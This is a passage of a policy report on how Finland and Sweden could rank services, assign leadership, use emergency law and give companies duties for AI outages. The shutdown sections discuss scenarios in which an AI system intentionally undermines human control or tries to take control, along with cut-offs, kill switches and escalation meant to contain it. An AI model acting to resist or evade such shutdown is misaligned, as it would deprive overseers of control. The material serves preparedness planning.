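Electricity and communications belong near the top of most rankings because so much else relies on them. But a simple list is not enough, because the dependencies between AI and these services run both ways, as Pendleton and colleagues point out. AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator, in turn, might use an AI service to plan the restart after a blackout. If that service runs in a data centre on the same grid, the operator may lose it once the centre's backup generators run out of fuel.

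To solve that problem, the operator has to make sure that it can restart the grid without the AI service, just as some Spanish power stations could restart without outside electricity in 2025. Ranking electricity above AI, or AI above electricity, does not remove the circular dependence. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a single authority to deal with the links between water, power and data. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the energy and computing industries also increasingly rely on the same component technologies, so a shortage of those components could affect both at once.

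The Carnegie study may understate the risk to payments. Its example of an AI failure at a bank is an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failure at a utility could cut off power or water. That comparison works for a single mistake, but if a faulty update made several banks' fraud screening reject most card payments in one region, people could be unable to buy food or fuel even though the payment network was working.

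Planners need to rank individual health services rather than health care as a whole, because health care includes some of the most and least urgent uses of AI. If a system that drafts doctors' notes stops, doctors can type the notes themselves. If scans are read more slowly, a queue forms, which is dangerous for a patient with a suspected stroke but only inconvenient for one with a sore knee. The supply of medicines can become urgent within hours, and it may fail at a company that no doctor has heard of.

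Food and water have physical buffers. Most households have food for a day or two, and a full reservoir keeps supplying taps for a while after pump scheduling fails. These buffers don't last equally long for everyone, since a hospital kitchen with one delivery a day has less slack than a family with a freezer.

In public administration, the obvious effect is a backlog like the one in the fourteen-day case. A less visible danger is errors in shared data. Försvarsdepartementet points out that most other organisations need the state's basic data to do their essential work. If an AI system that updates a register of this data introduced errors, those errors could reach agencies that use no AI.

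The leadership's picture of events should rank higher than its small number of users suggests. Ministers use it to decide who gets help first, so an error in it affects every other function. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes how systems that act without human oversight or provide the main basis for federal decisions are spreading rapidly in the US government. Swedish organisations have become better at situation reporting, according to MCF. But if AI tools summarise those reports, a minister could receive a fluent summary that leaves out the one municipality without water, and that omission would be harder to notice than a late report.

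### A ranking procedure

The method is to map the dependencies, then compare two times, then weigh the people affected. Similar methods are common in business continuity planning, where an organisation starts from what it must deliver and works back to what it needs.

#### Map the dependencies

A hospital pharmacy that uses no AI can still depend on it through its suppliers, even if it would in good faith write "none" on a questionnaire about AI dependencies. Its wholesaler may use an AI service to decide what to stock, and the wholesaler's haulier may use another to plan its routes. If both services run on the same company's model, one outage could disrupt both the stocking and the delivery of medicine.

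The planner therefore has to ask suppliers, and then the suppliers' suppliers, "Which of your deliveries to us would stop, slow down or go wrong if this model were unavailable for fourteen days?" Asking only "Do you use AI?" is too vague. Some suppliers won't know, and some will refuse to answer unless a contract or law requires it. The planner should record their dependency as unknown rather than as absent. The Finnish Government already asks for risk assessments to include supply chains and subcontractors.

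The planner then draws an arrow from each service to whatever relies on it, and does the same for the fallbacks. If the pharmacy plans to order by telephone, it needs the telephone network and someone at the wholesaler who can take an order without the AI system. A fallback that relies on the same provider as the normal service won't work when that provider fails.

#### Compare the two times

For each service, the planner estimates two times from the moment the service stops. The first is the time until serious harm, meaning harm that people can't repair later by catching up on missed work. The second is the time until a fallback works, including the hours people spend waiting for the service to return before they switch. If serious harm would occur before the fallback works, there is a gap in protection.

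*Gap = time until the fallback works − time until serious harm*

These figures are invented, for a region of 300,000 people:

| Service | Serious harm after | Fallback works after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine ordering | 2 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Card payments | 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Water control | 48 hours | 4 hours | None, with 44 hours to spare |

Water control ranks last because the utility can switch to manual control long before anyone is in danger. A ranking by importance alone would probably have put it first, since everybody needs water, and the region would have spent its money on the service that least needed the extra protection.

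The other two functions, card payments and medicine ordering, are harder to rank. Card payments have a gap twelve times as long, but a failure in medicine ordering starts to cause harm 22 hours earlier. Dividing the time until the fallback works by the time until harm starts doesn't help, because the result is three for both.

#### Weigh the people affected

Suppose 150 patients need medicines that cannot wait, and 6,000 people, 2 percent of the population, have neither cash nor enough food at home. If all of them suffer for the whole gap, the totals are:

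- Medicine ordering: 150 people × 4 hours = 600 person-hours.
- Card payments: 6,000 people × 48 hours = 288,000 person-hours.

The total hours people would spend without the service are 480 times higher for card payments than for medicine ordering. But an hour without a life-saving drug is much worse than an hour without money for food, and the planner has to decide how much worse. Card payments come first unless the planner thinks an hour without the drug is more than 480 times as bad.

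The sum can inform the decision but not settle it. Here there is a good case for putting medicine ordering first, because some of the 150 patients could die within hours, while shops and neighbours have a day to find ways of helping people without cash. A planner who disagrees can explain which figure is wrong. MCF's rules combine the number of people affected with severity more roughly. The threshold for drinking water is 20,000 people or one emergency hospital, so a small waterworks can count because it serves a hospital's patients.

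The function ranked first may not need most of the money. The hospital could close its gap by cutting its fallback time from six hours to two, or by keeping enough medicine on the wards to delay serious harm until after the sixth hour. The extra medicine might be cheap, which would leave the rest of the region's budget for card payments.

#### Correct the times

Three corrections can change the order, and the first concerns shared services. A service should take on the shortest deadline among the functions that depend on it and have no alternative. A telephone company may believe that its customers can manage for 12 hours without a connection, but if the pharmacy's fallback is to order by telephone, the lines it uses have to work within two hours. This is why electricity and communications usually rise in a ranking once planners map these dependencies.

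Planners need to calculate the gap differently when a system gives wrong results, because staff do not start the fallback until they notice the error. Suppose the water system keeps running but adds the wrong amount of a treatment chemical, and serious harm again begins after 48 hours. If a laboratory test reveals the mistake only after 60 hours, manual control starts at hour 64, which is 16 hours too late. The water system looked safest in an outage, but its gap is now four times as long as the one for medicine ordering. Planners need separate rankings for outages and for errors at scale.

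Outages can also be intermittent. According to the student thesis *Effects of Prolonged Electricity Supply Disruptions on Critical Entities*, providers of essential services were more sensitive to how many hours a day the power was off than to how many days the cuts continued. Providers varied greatly in how well they could cope, and their estimates grew less certain for longer disruptions. If AI outages have similar effects, which is only a guess, a hospital might cope better with a week of two-hour daily interruptions than with a single full day's outage. The planner should therefore ask about both the daily hours of an outage and the number of days it lasts.

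The two times are estimates, often by people with reasons to be optimistic, so it is worth recalculating the ranking with the fallback taking twice as long. In the table, water control still has 40 hours to spare then, so its place is fairly secure. If doubling an estimate reverses the order of two services, the planner should have somebody measure the actual fallback time before spending much money based on the ranking.

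### Measuring a whole country's capacity

A government may also want to know how ready the country is as a whole. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from disaster research to assess readiness for AI. It groups measurable indicators into three categories and tries them on Australia, using public data about the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical or biological attacks.

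| Category | What it covers | Australian findings on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | 30.5 percent of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5 percent |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | A national response centre that works around the clock |
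| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Only 15 percent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |

The exercise produced some useful suggestions, such as better medical stockpiles and more cybersecurity staff. A ministry could also use the categories to identify what information it lacks, such as how many hospitals have trained for a chemical attack.

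The indicators are less useful for judging whether a country is ready. Gandhi and colleagues had no standard of adequate resilience to compare Australia with, and they gave no overall score. Some of their indicators also conflict. One international index ranked Australia's health system capacity fifth in the world, yet the country had 2.5 hospital beds per thousand people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. Another index placed it in the top group for cybersecurity, even though only 15 percent of government bodies met the requirements. They improvised some of the evidence, using the number of software developers on GitHub to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals. They also used the AI model Claude to grade the national plan for chemical and biological incidents against a NATO standard, and the plan received a B-minus.

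Gandhi and his co-authors acknowledge most of these limits. They call the framework preliminary and note that it describes one point in time, while resilience keeps changing. They left out loss of control because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to handle it. They also suggested adding overreliance on AI later.

That last omission matters most for ranking. The framework assesses how well a country might withstand people who misuse AI, and it measures digital dependence by the share of Australians who use the internet, 97.1 percent. That share would be the same whether hospitals ordered medicines by hand or through a single AI provider. National indicators can help a government decide whether to invest in preparedness, but they cannot replace the map of dependencies or the two times.

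### When every sector calls itself critical

Rankings usually fail because nobody agrees to be ranked low. In their comments on the Swedish draft, SOFF and Teknikföretagen called the omission of defence companies a serious flaw and asked that these firms get priority for staff, electricity and water. They also warned against "inflation" in the term "essential". Both points may be right, but the defence companies are their own members, which makes it easier for them to argue for both.

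Sectors argue for a shorter list when a place on it brings duties. Svenskt Näringsliv (2026), the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, complained that the investment-screening rules defined "essential activity" far too broadly and wanted the agency to look for activities to remove. The list grew instead, and Lindahl's *The scope of the Swedish FDI Act is expanded* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions charging infrastructure and energy storage among the additions. But in *Remiss av MSB:s föreskrifter om vilka samhällsviktiga verksamheter som omfattas av lagen* (2026), the journalists' union Journalistförbundet asked for the media to be included, presumably because it would welcome more scrutiny of foreign owners. Planners should therefore treat a sector's claim to be critical partly as evidence of what it expects to gain or lose.

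SOFF and Teknikföretagen also report that companies wrongly believe they can be "classed" as essential and gain an advantage in public procurement. MCF (2026) found in its consultation on the investment rules that businesses still had difficulty working out whether they counted. MTFA, the agency that evaluates Swedish total defence, concluded that public agencies particularly need help identifying essential activities.

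The procedure offers some protection because each sector has to supply two times and a number of people, rather than just a descriptive label. A ministry could also require every sector to sort its AI-dependent services into three equal groups by priority. Banks, for example, would have to decide whether card payments or mortgage applications come first. This would be crude, and a sector with many urgent services could reasonably object. But engineers can't restore every service at once, and if nobody sets the order beforehand, they will probably start with whoever contacts them most often.

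Rankings also miss services that seem unimportant but that critical services depend on. During the pandemic, Swedish nurses and doctors could work only if somebody looked after their children, so childcare needed priority, but SOFF and Teknikföretagen recall that there were no clear guidelines. If an AI system that assigns staff to nurseries failed, a hospital could be short of nurses within hours, even though the system might look like a minor administrative tool.

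In *The Invisible Backbone*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US government recognise the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. It argues that government, defence and other infrastructure now rely on AI, yet nobody has mapped the sector's assets or set protection standards that match its importance. Better mapping would help, but "AI" is too large a category to rank. The same model may help a grid operator forecast demand and a shop write advertisements, and only the forecasting deserves priority in a shortage of computing power. A government could get much of the benefit by listing the specific AI services that vital functions rely on and the data centres that run them.

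Even a good ranking goes out of date. Suppose the water utility's four-hour fallback depends on three operators who know how to run the pumps by hand. If two retire and the third moves to another town, the utility may need 72 hours to find and brief replacements, which is 24 hours too long. Water control would then move from the bottom of the list towards the top, even though the AI system hadn't changed and nobody had bought or cancelled anything. The utility would learn this only if someone asked it to time the fallback again.

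## Deciding who leads and with what powers

Even when engineers have a good ranking of which services to restore first, somebody still has to give the order. In Finland and Sweden, that is normally the authority that runs or supervises the service day to day. This rule works well for a burst water main, but it is harder to apply to an AI failure that hits card payments, home care and the tax register on the same morning, because no single authority is responsible for all three.

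### The authority that has the task keeps it

In Finland and Sweden, the body with legal responsibility for a matter in normal times, called the competent authority, keeps that responsibility in a crisis. This avoids the delay of handing over to a special staff, and it means that the people making decisions about hospitals, for example, already know the hospitals. Sund writes in *Internal security policy of Finland* that competent authorities also lead the response to serious cyber incidents in Finland, each within its own mandate. He adds that companies and communities own most of the infrastructure and have the technical means to protect it. The competent authority may therefore depend on them for most of what it wants to do.

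Finland's Security Committee is a permanent, broad-based body in which the different parties prepare together. It writes statements and recommendations, usually at the request of the responsible ministry or another member, and it guided the work on the national cyber security strategy. It coordinates but does not command, so a ministry could ignore advice it disliked during a failure. The government has also been revising its own role, and in April 2026 it adopted a resolution on how to manage security at government level, as the news agency Report describes in *Government of Finland issues resolution on National Security Concept*.

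In Sweden, each preparedness sector has a lead agency that coordinates planning, but the other agencies in the sector keep their own tasks. The financial supervisor leads the financial services sector, and the Post and Telecom Authority leads the electronic communications sector. The contingencies agency, renamed MCF in January 2026, still cannot command any of these agencies.

### Who would own an AI failure

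Suppose again that 190 Swedish municipalities lose access to an AI provider's service for fourteen days. Sweden has never had to divide up the work of responding to such a failure, so the division below is inferred from the usual tasks of the bodies involved.

| Part of the problem | Likely owner |
|---|---|
| Home-care visits and social assistance | Each municipality |
| Disrupted card payments | Banks, under the financial supervisor |
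| A suspected attack | The police and cybersecurity authorities |
| A foreign government's order to the provider | The Swedish government |
| Talking to the provider on everyone's behalf | Unclear |
| Sharing out scarce replacement capacity | Unclear |
| Ordering a faulty model off across the country | Unclear |

If no one is responsible for the unclear parts, 190 municipalities would each call the provider, and a hospital might lose the last spare capacity on a rival service to an advertising company.

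The gap also exists outside Sweden. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that regulators, infrastructure operators, AI companies and cloud providers each control part of the response, and nobody has authority over all of it. In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) found that the government's AI Action Plan left questions about authorities unresolved.

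Mengesha proposes a registry in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios and each organisation would file in advance what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it would use. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps, so it could spot before a failure that, for example, 190 municipalities planned to hire the same three consultants. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and Mengesha expects organisations to resist written triggers because they limit discretion.

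On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A prime minister in the chair can settle disputes between ministries that a coordinating agency could only mediate. The arrangement may not be final, since the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* offered Burnham's government further advice in December.

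The attack also exposed a difficulty in giving AI incidents their own leadership. Four days after the attack, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled it, while other government statements described this only as likely, as Martin reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). If a special body led only AI incidents, officials could have spent those four days unsure whether it should lead the response.

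It would be safer for the authority responsible for the disrupted function to lead, whatever the cause. For failures that hit several sectors, the government would name one lead agency in advance and give it a small technical unit to deal with the AI provider. Which agency is chosen probably matters less than whether hospitals know how to contact it.

### What emergency law adds

Finland's Emergency Powers Act gives the government extra powers only when emergency conditions exist and its ordinary powers are not enough. In March 2020 the government and the president jointly found that the pandemic met the conditions. The government then activated specific powers by decree, and parliament decided whether they could stay in force.

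A 2022 amendment, written with hybrid attacks in mind, extended the definition of an emergency to include serious threats to services such as payments, energy supply and essential information systems. The threat must endanger vital functions widely. Because the definition depends on a threat's effects, a long AI outage could probably qualify. A benefits model that wrongly rejects claims might not, since the harm builds up one household at a time and may never paralyse a vital function.

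When COVID-19 arrived, Swedish law gave the government fewer powers in peacetime, because the constitution reserved the widest exceptional powers for war and the danger of war. Parliament had to write a temporary pandemic act, which took effect only in January 2021. A government facing an AI failure with no hostile state behind it might also have to start by passing a new law, with much less time to do so.

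Ordering a model offline is a separate problem, because much of emergency law is about keeping things running, for instance by rationing fuel. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider, so governments should not rely on this power in the first hours of an emergency. A national government could act sooner by telling its own agencies and critical operators to disconnect from the model, if its laws allow that. Planners in both countries should get a legal opinion on this before an emergency.

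### When an incident becomes an emergency

Emergency powers are of little use if nobody knows when to invoke them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies escalate risks in different ways, and experts disagree about which warning signs matter.

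Somani and colleagues recommend that governments, developers and others agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would write and practise escalation protocols, while governments would open channels for disclosure and protect whistleblowers. These steps are sensible, but a country that relied only on developers' protocols would leave the first judgement to the company that stands to lose most from a shutdown. A Nordic government would also want an authority that can declare an emergency without the developer's agreement.

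China has included AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the country's usual four phases of emergency management to generative AI services. The first phase is preparing for incidents and trying to prevent them, the second is watching for signs of trouble, the third is responding, and the last is repairing the damage. The guidelines also sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the level depends on factors such as the importance of the service and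 its data and the size of the business losses.

Finland's security strategy has nothing comparable for AI. A severity scale would help a Finnish duty officer move from a general sense that an incident is bad to a specific level with defined consequences. But the Chinese guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese measures deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

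The Chinese government has also shown how a limited restriction can work. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns, but left it running elsewhere. Officials warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or production data. A Nordic government could probably copy this restriction more easily than any other.

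### Automatic cut-offs and authorised escalation

Restricting office software will not stop a loss of control, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for these catastrophic cases. It classifies events by whether anything is working against the people responding. An AI system intentionally undermines human control in an adversarial event, while people lose control for structural reasons in an accidental one. For example, many AI agents may be interacting faster than people can supervise them, or a society may have relied on AI for so long that it can no longer manage without it.

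Gruetzemacher proposes automatic cut-offs for accidental events. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An AI cut-off would separate systems driving one another out of control, so that people could investigate and then restore service fairly quickly.

For adversarial events, he proposes authorised escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each requiring approval from a higher level of government than the last. Officials keep a restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too early would undo their progress.

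Gruetzemacher divides the restrictions into three classes according to how much infrastructure they affect.

| Class | Extent | Automatic cut-offs | Authorised escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Kill switches, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating one system |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Denying computing power, restricting networks, acting with other states |
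| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries, only in extreme cases | Shutting down electricity and production despite catastrophic side effects |

A Class 2 shutdown could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human power over the future, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He thinks automatic cut-offs are generally unsuitable for this kind of shutdown because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

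The framework fits dependence on AI less well. A government order to take one popular model offline could stop home-care scheduling in 190 municipalities. It would still look like a light restriction, because it closes no network or power station. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was this kind of restriction. Planners should therefore classify restrictions by the services that would stop as well as by the equipment involved.

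On the first morning, it may be unclear whether an event is accidental or adversarial. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not explained how to tell, and he leaves out detection and verification altogether. The two responses conflict, since a cut-off is meant for a quick restart and escalation for a long hold. One compromise would be to let a machine cut the connection but require a named person to approve the restart.

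He also wants cut-offs to fail safe, meaning that a damaged one should disconnect the system. That is right for a data centre full of misbehaving agents, but for a hospital, disconnection is safe only if the fallback works. Automatic disconnection can also make matters worse, as it did in the Iberian blackout.

### Why fallbacks make a shutdown easier to order

Gruetzemacher argues that preparedness affects whether ministers order a shutdown, as well as how the country copes afterwards. Ministers will hesitate to order even a necessary shutdown if they expect it to leave people without food or medicine, and are more likely to act if they know the country can manage. He adds that credible preparations might deter an AI system from trying to take control. This second argument depends on assumptions about how such a system would reason, whereas the first assumes only that ministers are ordinarily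 cautious.

He suggests that the threshold for a restriction should be roughly proportional to the damage the restriction would do. A simple formula, which is not his, makes it possible to test the idea:

*Shut down if p × e × H > S*

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts.
- *e* is the share of the harm that a shutdown would avert.
- *H* is the harm a catastrophe would do.
- *S* is the cost of the shutdown, in the same units as *H*.

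The lowest chance of catastrophe that justifies a shutdown is *S* ÷ (*e* × *H*), where *S* is the harm the shutdown does, *H* is the harm a catastrophe would do, and *e* is the share of *H* the shutdown would avert. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a shutdown would avert half of it. In a country without fallbacks, the shutdown does 40 units of harm, so the threshold is 40 ÷ 500, or 8 percent. If fallbacks reduce that harm to 10 units, the threshold drops to 2 percent.

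A government that put the chance at 5 percent would expect the shutdown to avert 25 units of harm. That would not justify a shutdown that caused 40 units of harm, but it would easily justify one that caused 10. Two governments with the same evidence and values could reach opposite decisions because one had kept paper lists in its hospitals, which would make a shutdown less harmful there.

In the British attack, for example, officials took welfare and pension websites down as a precaution, but payments continued, as Martin reported. If the precaution had also stopped pension payments, officials would have needed much better evidence before acting.

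#### False alarms and unknown odds

A low threshold also means more false alarms. Suppose a real emergency begins in one week out of every thousand, and a monitoring system detects 90 percent of such emergencies but raises the alarm in 2 percent of ordinary weeks. In 100,000 weeks there would be 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4 percent of alarms would be real.

The prepared country, with its threshold of 2 percent, should then shut down at every alarm, even though it would shut down unnecessarily about 22 times for each real emergency. This is worthwhile under the formula, but in practice some hospitals would stop obeying after the third false alarm, and ministers would demand a higher threshold. Mengesha warns that false positives erode credibility in this way, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Planners should add the lost trust to *S*, although it is hard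 to quantify.

Any estimate of *p* has to come from judgement, because there has been no catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate. If three advisers put the chance at 3, 6 and 12 percent, only the third would support a shutdown in the unprepared country, but all three would in the prepared one. Fallbacks therefore make the disagreement about the odds matter less, even though they don't resolve it.

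Replacing *p* with something a duty officer can observe would also help. For example, the plan could call for disconnection if a developer cannot show within an hour that it can stop its own system. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* lists pre-agreed escalation thresholds among the participants' priorities for preparation, though people need to rehearse a threshold before they can trust it.

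#### Whether to wait

The formula covers only two choices, but officials can also investigate for a few more hours. Suppose that *p* is 6 percent now, and that six hours of work would show either that there is no danger (80 percent likely) or that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The delay would reduce the share of harm averted from 0.5 to 0.3.

| Cost of shutdown | Net benefit of acting now | Net benefit of waiting |
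|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 − 40 = −10 | 0.2 × (90 − 40) = 10 |
| 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0.2 × (90 − 10) = 16 |

A country with fallbacks does better to act at once, while a country without them does better to wait. The time saved is perhaps a better argument for fallbacks than the lower threshold for acting, because in a fast-moving event, acting hours earlier may matter more than being able to act at a lower probability.

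The result depends heavily on *e*, however. If the same model keeps running in other countries, a national shutdown might avert only a tenth of the harm. The prepared country's threshold would then rise from 2 percent to 10 percent, above the unprepared country's original threshold. Years of work on fallbacks could therefore be worth little if neighbouring countries learn of the danger a day late.

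### Alerts across borders

Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a government must report even a single case of smallpox immediately. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI, proposing a short list of events that would always trigger an international response. The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a developer's loss of control over its system. The paper argues for acting before anyone has confirmed harm, because a developer may see the danger but not the harm, which may occur elsewhere. Most of the triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI apply only after harm has occurred.

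Gomez and colleagues include these events in a set of eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident internationally, send other countries an alert, or discard it. Another criterion groups small incidents that share a root cause. If a faulty update caused a few wrong benefit decisions in each of several countries, each country might see nothing worth reporting, but the incidents together could qualify.

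When applied to ten incidents, the criteria led to escalation in five, including a state's AI-assisted espionage campaign, and to an alert in two. The other three were ruled out, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Psychological harm spread over many people was difficult to score because it did not fit the severity scales. The test mainly covered incidents that rules might miss, so it provides little evidence on how often the criteria would alarm other countries unnecessarily. The false-alarm calculation suggests that this is just as important.

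Alerts also need recipients. In the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), from The Next Web, notes that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could still help its members warn one another, but it could not ensure that they hear of a failure that begins in either country.

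Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would commit developers to reporting incidents quickly, among other things. Chatham House suggests using existing institutions, such as the Financial Stability Board, whose arrangements for financial crises could extend to shocks caused by AI. This would avoid waiting for a treaty, but it would work much better for a banking crisis than for a rogue AI system.

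Nobody yet has the job of declaring an international AI emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* identifies this gap as institutional rather than technical. In public health, the WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. Governments also disagree about how widely to share warnings. In the exercises that RAND describes, participants debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of allies or more broadly, perhaps even with adversaries. A Nordic planner should assume that a warning may come late and without details, as the cryptography disclosure did.

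### Limits on the power to switch off

A government that wanted to silence an AI service for its own reasons could misuse the shutdown formula by exaggerating the harm. If *H* is a million rather than a thousand, even the unprepared country's threshold falls to 0.008 percent, and almost any suspicion would justify a shutdown. Fallbacks make this worse in one respect, because people will resist a shutdown less if it does them little harm.

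The definition of an emergency has to be narrow. China's categories of AI incident include breaches of "content security", according to MLex, so the system that handles cyberattacks can also handle forbidden speech. A Nordic law could require a serious threat to life or to a vital function, and state that unwelcome content does not count.

The law could also require stronger evidence for longer orders. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm. A three-day halt costs 4 units and averts a tenth of that harm, while a two-month halt costs 100 and averts half. The short halt is justified if the chance of catastrophe is above 4 percent, and the long one only if it is above 20 percent. One official could therefore be allowed to order a three-day halt on limited evidence. The order would then lapse unless a second body had examined the evidence and parliament had approved an extension.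 Users who lost a service through a mistaken order should be able to claim compensation, partly so that the cost of the mistake appears in somebody's budget.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. A company can hardly challenge an order without seeing the reasons for it, and Anthropic was in that position in June 2026. But some evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting round a model's safeguards. A court or a small group of members of parliament with security clearance could examine such evidence in private. In Finland, parliament's existing Intelligence Oversight Committee would be an obvious candidate, though its members would need technical advisers who do not work for the agency that gave the order.

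## Giving duties to firms

A minister may be able to order an AI model offline, but companies have to keep supplying medicines and electricity and processing payments while it is off. In Finland, private firms own and run most critical infrastructure. The state achieves much of its preparedness by persuading them to cooperate, and backs this with contracts and a few legal duties. The same mix could work for AI failures, although it is weakest when the supplier is a foreign company.

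### How Finland draws companies in

Finnish officials call this work security of supply, which means keeping critical production, services and infrastructure going through serious disruption. The National Emergency Supply Agency coordinates it through a network of authorities, companies and associations called the National Emergency Supply Organisation. Each sector of the network monitors preparedness in a broad field, such as energy or finance. Within the sectors, pools do the practical planning for single industries, such as electricity, ports or insurance. *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*, from the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK), counts 1,500 critical companies and about thirty pools.

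Businesses manage the pools. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Public–private partnership*, the pools also decide which companies in their industry are critical. In construction, for example, the trade association Rakennusteollisuus RT and two others have signed a pool agreement with the agency. Their pool tracks the industry's resources and proposes ways to secure critical materials.

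In November 2025, when digital companies still shared a single pool, the National Emergency Supply Agency's board approved a new sector for them. The agency's *Security of supply of digital society strengthened* (2025) describes plans for the sector to include four new pools for critical digital companies and the existing Media Pool. The sector would be the obvious place for cloud and AI providers. The managing director of Microsoft Finland sat on the agency's last board, according to its *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*, so there is a precedent for involving a foreign supplier.

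The legal material in this section comes mainly from a Finnish act in force since 1 April 2026. Its text is in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 177/2025 vp* (2025), the parliament's reply to the government's bill. The AI examples below are inferences from the act.

| Instrument | What it does | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Companies must give the agency information it needs, free of charge, or risk a conditional fine | Asking a wholesaler which AI models it relies on |
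| Contract | The agency can reserve production or capacity for use in serious disruptions | Reserving computing power in a Finnish data centre |
| Grant | The agency can give temporary support where the market fails | Helping a small supplier build a manual ordering system |
| Voluntary work | Pools train, plan and exercise together | Comparing fallbacks across an industry |

Mapping dependencies is hard partly because some suppliers won't reveal which AI models they use, and the legal duty could help with this. The agency can demand even confidential information if it needs it to monitor critical industries or protect infrastructure, so it could probably ask a medicine wholesaler which models it uses without waiting for a law on AI.

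### What companies gain and pay

Companies pay little to join. According to the Chemical Industry Federation's *Security of supply*, members of the fuel and gas pools pay no fees and attend courses free, but cover their own travel. Staff time is presumably the larger cost. In return, companies get exercises, contacts and a better idea of what their suppliers and customers would do in a crisis. In the agency's surveys, they showed strong commitment and even asked for more exercises. But the respondents were companies and organisations already working in the network, so their answers are weak evidence about firms that stay away.

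A company can legally stay out of its pool. It misses the training and contacts, but it still has to answer the agency's requests for information. A company that takes public money has a firmer obligation. A stockpiling amendment published by the justice ministry (Oikeusministeriö, 2026) requires a company that misuses its subsidised stock to repay the subsidy with interest.

Goodwill has not been enough for companies to keep up with cyberattacks. The agency interviewed a record 140 critical companies and found that their cyber capabilities were still at their 2022 level, although cybercrime had increased. This suggests that willing companies can fail to improve as the threat grows, but it doesn't prove that compulsion would have worked better, because there was no comparable group under stricter rules.

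The 2026 reform also shifted some influence from business to the state. Companies had held half the seats on the agency's board, which approved its budget. Parliament replaced the board with a steering group of officials and two business experts, which only advises the ministry. Ekonomiutskottet's *Betänkande EkUB 22/2025 rd* (2025), the report of parliament's commerce committee on the bill, records fears that officials would dominate the pools as well. The committee insisted that joining a pool must always be voluntary and that a business representative must chair each pool, but it still thought the balance between officials and business was partly an open question.

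### Sweden's arrangements

In Sweden, the authorities initiate planning. A 1982 law requires companies to take part in total defence planning and supply information when an authority asks. Telecom operators and banks have their own cooperation groups with the state, but Sweden has no equivalent of Finland's network of pools, which covers most critical industries.

The civil defence agency encourages businesses to practise continuity management, which includes working out how long they can operate without each resource. The two-week target in the Swedish planning assumptions also applies to companies that run vital functions.

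The two systems therefore have opposite weaknesses. Swedish companies have a clear number to plan for, but many have had trouble working out whether their activities count as essential, and so whether the number applies to them. Finnish companies are more likely to know that they are critical, because people from their own industry have told them so. For AI, it would make sense to combine the Swedish number with the Finnish way of choosing companies.

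### Duties for three groups

The following duties extend Nordic practice and are not part of any current Finnish or Swedish plan.

| Group | Duties | How to check |
|---|---|---|
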